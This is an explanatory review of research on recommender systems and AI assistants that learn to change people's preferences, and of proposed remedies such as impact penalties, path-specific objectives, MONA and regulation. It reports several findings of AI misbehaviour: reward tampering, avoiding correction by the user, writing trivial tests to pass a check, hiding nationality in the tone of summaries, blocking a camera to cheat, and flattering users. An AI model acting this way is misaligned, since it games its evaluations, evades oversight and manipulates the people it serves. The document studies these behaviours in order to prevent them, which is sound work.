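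The obvious alternative is to compare the world with how it would have been if the system had done nothing. This baseline led Krakovna and colleagues' robot to another absurd behavior, *offsetting*. The robot earned a reward for rescuing a vase from the end of a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken without the robot, so an intact vase counted as a departure from the baseline. After collecting its reward, the robot put the vase back on the belt to avoid the penalty.

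An influence budget could have the same effect on a reading tutor. The tutor uses up part of its budget every week that a pupil enjoys books more than they otherwise would. Once the pupil has passed the test that the tutor is rewarded for, the tutor can save budget by putting the pupil off reading again. *Low impact agency* (2023) adds that this kind of baseline ignores the harm the reversal itself may do. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing educational software with a human tutor instead. The software could then have about as much influence as a teacher, but somebody would have to decide which teacher is the standard.

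Krakovna and colleagues' solution compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, and takes everything the system did earlier as given. The system is penalized once for each change and gains nothing by undoing it. But sometimes it should undo a change. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, discuss a robot that leaves the front door open on its way to the shops, which could let the wind knock over a vase. Under this baseline, the robot gets no credit for closing the door. A recommender that had frightened someone with alarming news would also get no credit for calming them down, and might even be penalized a second time for changing their mood. Lindner and colleagues conclude that no existing baseline prevents the bad kind of offsetting while allowing the good kind.

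They also point out that doing nothing can be dangerous, as it would be for a system driving a car on a motorway. And where small actions have large, unpredictable consequences, almost any action leads far from the baseline. Small actions often affect people this way, since a single video can start somebody on a hobby that lasts for years. A strong penalty would then stop the recommender from doing much, while a weak one would allow harmful changes along with harmless ones. The problem would get worse as systems got better at predicting people, because they would foresee more of these consequences.

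### Is a random feed natural?

Carroll and colleagues call the changes in people's preferences under random recommendations "natural preference shifts". Ideally, they would know how someone's preferences would develop if the person could see and take in all the available content. Nobody can collect that data, so they use random recommendations, which at least prevent the recommender from steering the person's preferences.

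But people without a recommender don't consume things at random. They search, ask friends and return to what they know. A random feed can also change what people like. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) describes the well-established finding that people tend to like things more as they encounter them more often. If 70 per cent of a service's music is pop, random selection exposes everyone mostly to pop and may increase their liking for it. The baseline then reflects the company's catalogue. Even in the simulation, random recommendations shifted users' preferences, in a direction that depended on attractors the researchers had placed.

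Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that designers should be even more careful about influence where inaction is especially hard to define. This is sensible, but it doesn't give designers a number to put into the formula.

Ashton and Franklin find the reasoning behind the 2022 method promising, but they object that people welcome some changes to their preferences, and even a perfect baseline would not solve that problem. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes a six-week study by Liang and Willemsen that may be an example. Spotify users explored music with a tool that nudged them, and some of the change in their listening profiles lasted after the nudging ended. People who set out to broaden their taste would presumably welcome that change, but the method would penalize a recommender that helped them make it.

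Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalize some harmless policies. They also propose a more modest use, in which a company simulates a new policy before release and has people examine any large departure from the baselines. This seems the better use for now, because a false alarm then takes an afternoon to check, whereas a false alarm in training makes the recommender avoid something good.

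### Preferences that nobody can observe

Either use requires estimates of preferences, which depend on the choice model. In the standard model, the probability of choosing item $x$ is proportional to $e^{\beta\, x^\top u}$, where $\beta$ measures how consistently the person picks what they value most. Suppose a user picks one of two items 88 per cent of the time. The formula gives this result whether that item is worth 1 point more to the user and $\beta = 2$, or 2 points more and $\beta = 1$. A researcher therefore can't tell from choices alone whether someone has come to like an item more or has only become more consistent in choosing it.

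This matters because Russell's original worry was that recommenders would make people more predictable, and because people in the simulation choose more predictably at the attractors. Carroll and colleagues avoided the ambiguity by giving their method the correct $\beta$ for every preference. When they supplied somewhat wrong values, the estimates remained usable but the predictions of users' choices got worse, so a company might notice the mistake. If two explanations predicted the same choices, though, the company wouldn't have that sign of a mistake. The method also treats a preference as whatever explains the next choice, so it can't represent a long-standing wish that the person seldom acts on.

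### Real users

Nobody appears to have published a trial of such a penalty on real users since 2022. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues still listed work with real human data as future work.

The closest study, *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (Rystrøm, 2023), measures influence but does not try to reduce it. It analysed Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018 with a measure called Barrier-to-Exit, which estimates how hard it is for users to change their preferences. The analysis concentrated on users whose preferences had changed, which leaves out anyone the barrier had stopped from changing. Rystrøm also warns that the measure may not capture what it is meant to.

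Engineers do track changing preferences in real data, but to improve recommendations. *Preference-Drift-Aware Subsequence Learning and Hierarchical Context Fusion for Long-Sequence Generative Recommendation* (2026) describes a system that divides a user's long history wherever their preferences seem to have shifted. On records from the shopping site Taobao and two video and film datasets, this made recommendations more accurate and reduced the computation needed. A similar technique might help to detect preference shifts that a recommender has caused, although the record of a shift isn't enough to identify its cause.

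*Not All Videos Become Outdated* (2024) describes a dataset from the video app Kuaishou, which recommended randomly selected videos to 27,284 users over 30 days and recorded 1.3 million interactions. That is an average of fewer than two per user per day, so these users presumably saw mostly ordinary recommendations. The data can help to measure what users liked at the time, but not how their tastes would have developed on a random feed.

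A chronological feed is a more practical baseline, because platforms can run one for months without driving people away, and several of the political trials used one. But the trial by Gauthier and colleagues showed that a chronological feed can still reflect the algorithm's earlier influence on whom people follow. To avoid that influence, a company would have to start with people who had never used its recommender, which on an established platform means new users.

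## Removing the gain from influence

A penalty leaves the gain from influence in place. Developers can instead calculate the reward so that changing a person adds nothing to it. The system then has no incentive to change people or to avoid changing them, so it may still do so by accident.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what we want for it and deliberately interfering with it can easily do harm. Political beliefs are an example. Removing a system's gain from influencing something delicate protects it only if it is also *stable*, meaning that side effects are unlikely to damage it. The paper compares something delicate and stable to a puzzle box, which opens when pressed in the right spots but stays shut even when used as a mallet.

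### Leaving one path out of the score

In the recommender diagram by Everitt, Carey and colleagues, a path-specific objective counts the direct effect of posts on clicks but excludes any effect that comes from changing users' opinions.

1. Mark the users' opinions as off limits.
2. Choose a default action, such as showing apolitical posts, and estimate the opinions users would hold after it.
3. Score each possible choice of posts by the clicks it would get from users with those default opinions.
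4. Train the recommender to maximize that score.

Let $Z_a$ be the opinions that result from action $a$, and let $\bar a$ be the default action. The system maximizes $U(a, Z_{\bar a})$ instead of $U(a, Z_a)$. In the earlier example, political posts got 60 clicks per 100, but would get only 40 if users had the opinions they would have formed after apolitical posts. Suppose that apolitical posts get 45.

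| Posts shown | Clicks from users as the posts leave them | Clicks from users with default opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Political | 60 | 40 |
| Apolitical | 45 | 45 |

A system trained the ordinary way picks the political posts, while one given path-specific training picks the apolitical ones. But if political posts got 50 clicks from users with default opinions, the system with path-specific training would pick them too, and users' opinions would shift just as much as under ordinary training.

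Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this indifference with an agent trying to reach an ice cream. The long way earns 1 point because the ice cream melts, and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. An agent that scores its plans as if the person will stay put takes the long way. But if this second agent sometimes acts at random, it may push the person in by accident and then take the short way. Similarly, a recommender that had accidentally made Bob a conspiracy theorist might then cater to his new taste if its designers updated the default to his current opinions at each step.

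The researchers also tested the method on Krueger and colleagues' toy news service. They marked users' interests as off limits but let the recommender earn loyalty. Interests still drifted, though less than under ordinary selection, and even random recommendations changed them somewhat. Accuracy barely fell, and training took less than 15 per cent longer. Context swapping, Krueger's remedy, slowed the drift at first but led to more of it later.

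### What the designers need to know

Someone has to draw the diagram, decide which parts of a person are off limits, and estimate opinions that nobody formed. For a single step, an experiment similar to Google's method for studying ads can help. Researchers could show one group apolitical posts for a while, then show it political posts and count the clicks.

Farquhar and colleagues explain that when there are several steps, no experiment can measure the quantity without further assumptions. Suppose a post makes people visit more often. The extra visits produce more clicks, which should count, but they also shape opinions, and the calculation should exclude that influence. It therefore has to treat the same user as visiting more often when it counts clicks and no more often when it works out opinions. A simulation can include such a user, but then the result depends on the simulation.

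Even with perfect causal knowledge, the method doesn't prevent harm that brings the recommender no gain. The researchers' own example is a user for whom the most interesting content is also radicalizing. If an extreme video gets 12 clicks from viewers whose preferences it hasn't changed and a moderate one gets 10, the recommender shows the extreme one. A penalty on influence could prevent this. The method also can't prevent the angry replies on X, because that feedback loop can run without changing anyone's preferences.

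### Learning what people want without steering the answer

Some systems learn their goal while pursuing it. Suppose Alice's assistant asks her what she wants to eat and then gets a reward for providing it. If fast food is easier to order, the assistant can gain by asking when she is tired and hungry.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) calls such a learning process *riggable*. In its example, a child asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as a goal. A child who adopts the goal of becoming a banker gets 10 points for achieving it, while a child who adopts the goal of becoming a doctor gets 1 point for achieving it. The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", so a child who wants the highest score asks the mother. The child would still ask her if doing so reduced the score by 1 point under either goal, because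 $10 - 1 = 9$ is more than 1.

A process is *unriggable* if the system's behaviour can't change the goal it will learn on average. In symbols, the sum

$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi)\, e(h)$$

must be the same for every policy $\pi$, where $h$ is a possible history of actions and observations and $e(h)$ is the average reward function the system would adopt after it.

Riggable learners can also avoid learning about their goal. In a small grid world, Armstrong and colleagues placed a learner between a pile of money and a stethoscope. Both parents would have said "doctor", but the learner gave each career a weight of one half until it asked. Taking the money without asking therefore scored $5 - 0.1 = 4.9$ after a small penalty for the move, while asking would have left it with a goal worth at most 1 point. It learned never to ask. An assistant with this flaw would avoid asking Alice about her diet whenever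 it expected her answer to lower its score.

An AI system can still gain from influencing its goal even if it can't change the goal's average. Armstrong and colleagues imagine a chess program that plays white or black depending on a coin toss and normally gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule so that it gets the reward if the other side wins. White's victory is the goal half the time whether or not it does this, so the process is unriggable, but the program will reverse the rule because losing at chess is easier than winning.

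They therefore propose a stricter condition, *uninfluenceable* learning, in which the goal depends only on facts the system can't change. One way to do this is to have the system maximize the reward that someone would have written down in an hour's time if nobody had switched the system on. The system can still tamper with the note the person actually writes, but it learns nothing by doing so about what they would have written if it had stayed off.

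The goal would be whatever Alice would have wanted without the assistant. The assistant would then gain nothing by choosing when to ask her, but it would also have to disregard anything she came to want for good reasons while using it. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a process people can modify while the system runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers who rule out rigging have to settle much in advance.

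### Scoring the future by today's reward

A simpler approach is to plan with the current reward function. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) considers systems whose reward function may change while they run. Let $S_t$ be the state of the world and $\Theta_t$ the reward function at step $t$. At step $k$, an ordinary system maximizes $\sum_{t>k} R(S_t; \Theta_t)$, so it can gain by changing later reward functions. A system using the simpler approach instead maximizes $\sum_{t>k} R(S_t; \Theta_k)$, which evaluates every later state with the reward function from step $k$.

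The outcome depends on whether the system plans for how a new reward function would change its later actions. In Everitt and colleagues' grid world, a robot should collect diamonds, but its initial reward function mistakenly favours rocks. The user corrects the mistake if the robot passes by, and the robot can also reach the settings itself.

- An ordinary robot changes the settings so that rocks and diamonds both earn points, and collects both.
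- A robot that scores by its current reward function and plans for changes avoids the user, because a correction would stop it from collecting rocks.
- A robot that scores by its current reward function and ignores the possibility of changes neither avoids the user nor touches the settings. It ends up collecting diamonds.

A recommender could work like the last robot if its developers trained it on clicks predicted by a fixed model of each user's preferences and updated the model themselves from time to time.

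However, the proof that such a system has no reason to influence its reward function assumes that the reward function doesn't directly affect the rest of the world. This is plausible for a file on a computer but not for a person's preferences. Suppose the assistant judges every outcome by the wish Alice had in January to eat healthily. It can still gain by putting her off fast food, because she will then order less of it. Holding the reward function fixed stops the assistant from gaining by changing how outcomes are judged, but it can still gain by changing Alice's preferences so that she acts differently.

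### Short-sighted training with a far-sighted judge

The fourth method shortens the horizon. This removes the reward for slow plans but also makes a system less capable. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to restore the lost foresight by adding a judge. At each step, the system maximizes

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward for action $a$ in state $s$, and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The system can learn long plans, but only if the overseer can see at each step why the step is a good idea.

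The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program, and its score depended on how well the program did on those tests. Another model checked that the tests were correct but not that they were varied. After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model was repeating a single trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only a list that was already in order, so a program that returned the list unchanged passed. The MONA model scored lower on its own tests but higher on independent ones.

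In the second setting, a model summarized a loan application without mentioning nationality, then made a decision from the summary. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. With 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, a model that relied on cash flow could average at most $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$. The ordinarily trained model scored higher by hiding nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing an English applicant more negatively than a Welsh applicant with the same finances. The MONA model scored close to 0.4, and changing the applicant's nationality did not affect its decisions.

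The third setting was a grid world where an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. It can cheat by first blocking a camera with another box, which lets it score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives figures from the original experiment's published data. Ordinary training led to cheating in 91.5 per cent of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7 per cent. With MONA and an ideal overseer, the figures were 0 and 99.9 per cent.

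All three settings concern tampering with an evaluation, and none includes a person whose preferences could change. The theory carries over to people, since Farquhar and colleagues prove that the system has no incentive to influence later states or rewards, but it still has an incentive to influence the overseer's approval of the current step. They say that MONA can't solve flattery within a single reply. Developers who train an assistant on ratings of single replies already use something close to this method, and they get assistants that flatter.

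The overseer must also judge a step by whether it looks sensible, not by what it leads to. When the researchers based approval on the decisions a fixed copy of the model made from the loan summaries, the hidden signals returned. Bob's case shows why. Showing him conspiracy content loses 100 points at once and gains 900 over the next nine steps. If the overseer bases approval on an accurate forecast of Bob's future clicks, the first push scores $-100 + 900 = 800$, the same total a long-horizon system would count.

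A real overseer would also make mistakes. Heath replaced the ideal overseer with models that had learned to predict good and bad behaviour. In the best version, the agent never cheated, but it did what it should in only 11.9 per cent of cases. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, against about a million in the original experiment, so it had probably learned too little to cheat or to succeed. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of early 2025, because a system trained with it also misses good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand.

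### Asking different people, or asking later

Companies can also change what they measure without changing the training algorithm. If a feed's reward comes from surveys instead of clicks, posts that merely provoke people into replying lose their advantage. This removes the gain from some kinds of influence but not from changing tastes, because someone with new tastes will answer the survey based on them.

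*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, the study of Twitter's ranking, also reordered the recorded tweets by what surveyed users said they wanted to see. The reordered feed contained less anger and less hostility towards the other side, but it may also have strengthened echo chambers. Nobody used this feed for any length of time, so the study can't show whether people's preferences would have developed differently.

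Developers of AI assistants can have someone other than the user rate the replies. In Chatbot Arena, users rating their own conversations favoured agreeable replies far more than paid workers did, which suggests that this would help. Using an independent rater removes the gain from pleasing the user, unless the rater is equally easy to please.

They can also ask later, as Kaiqu Liang and colleagues (2025) proposed, by having raters judge advice after seeing its simulated consequences. In their trial with people, assistants trained this way satisfied users more and helped them achieve their goals more often than assistants trained on immediate ratings did. A delay removes the reward for flattery that people come to regret, but it creates a reward for changing them so that they don't regret it, much as scoring everything by Bob's final preferences did. Farquhar and colleagues prefer judgments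 made in advance because feedback on outcomes can also reward plans that unfold over several steps. Neither timing prevents both flattery and slow influence, so the choice depends on which is the greater danger in a given product.

### Controls for users

On 13 October 2026, Meta announced controls that let Facebook users describe in their own words what they want to see. Users add or remove interests through a chatbot prompt, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*. Recommendations can change within the same session, but Meta combines these instructions with its existing signals, as Trattner (2026) explains in *You’ve Changed. Shouldn’t Your Algorithm?*

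The controls therefore limit what the system shows, but the system still gains from influencing people's preferences. They let people act on their meta-preferences, for example by asking for less of something they keep clicking on. But if those clicks still count toward recommendations, the system may gradually bring the topic back. On Meta's app Threads, requests to the algorithm last three days and run alongside the usual recommender, PPC Land reports.

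Trattner argues that when someone removes a topic, it should stay removed until they change their mind or a stated period ends. Researchers could check whether removed topics return early, but no one appears to have published such a test of the Facebook controls. A successful test would show only that the controls work as described. They would still not protect people who never open the settings or people whose wishes the feed has already changed.

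Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act is mostly about disclosure. It requires platforms to explain the main factors behind their recommendations and how users can influence them. Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer an option that doesn't rely on profiling. This limits how precisely the system can target a person, but only for those who choose the option. The closest evidence on the option's effect comes from trials of chronological feeds, which found little change in attitudes when people left an algorithmic feed.

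### Company rules and the EU's ban on manipulation

Developers also publish rules for their assistants. OpenAI's Model Spec of February 2025 tells the company's models not to flatter users or pursue an agenda of their own. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells the model to change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and not to exploit psychological weaknesses.

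Such rules limit manipulation itself, but they reduce the gain from it only if developers also build them into the reward, and then only for manipulation that the people or models applying the rules can recognize. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, an AI judge often missed the assistant's attempts to talk users out of booking. OpenAI published a rule against flattery about ten weeks before it released the flattering version of GPT-4o, so publishing a rule was clearly not enough. There is no comparable evidence on how much manipulation the rules have prevented.

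Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, in force since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate clause bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

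The ban covers systems whose objective or effect is to distort behaviour, so it can apply to systems that learn from ratings, even though their developers may never have intended any manipulation. An assistant that told a real pharmacist how to steal medication to pay for lottery tickets could plausibly fall under the ban. A feed that slightly changed its readers' political priorities probably wouldn't, since it need not deceive anyone and the harm to each reader would be hard to establish.

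A possible fine gives the company a reason to prevent manipulation, but it affects the system's reward only if the developers include it. No published study appears to have measured whether the ban has changed how companies train their systems. To enforce the ban against a system that learned manipulation from feedback, regulators would need to know what people would have decided without the system, and the companies hold most of the records regulators could use to find out.
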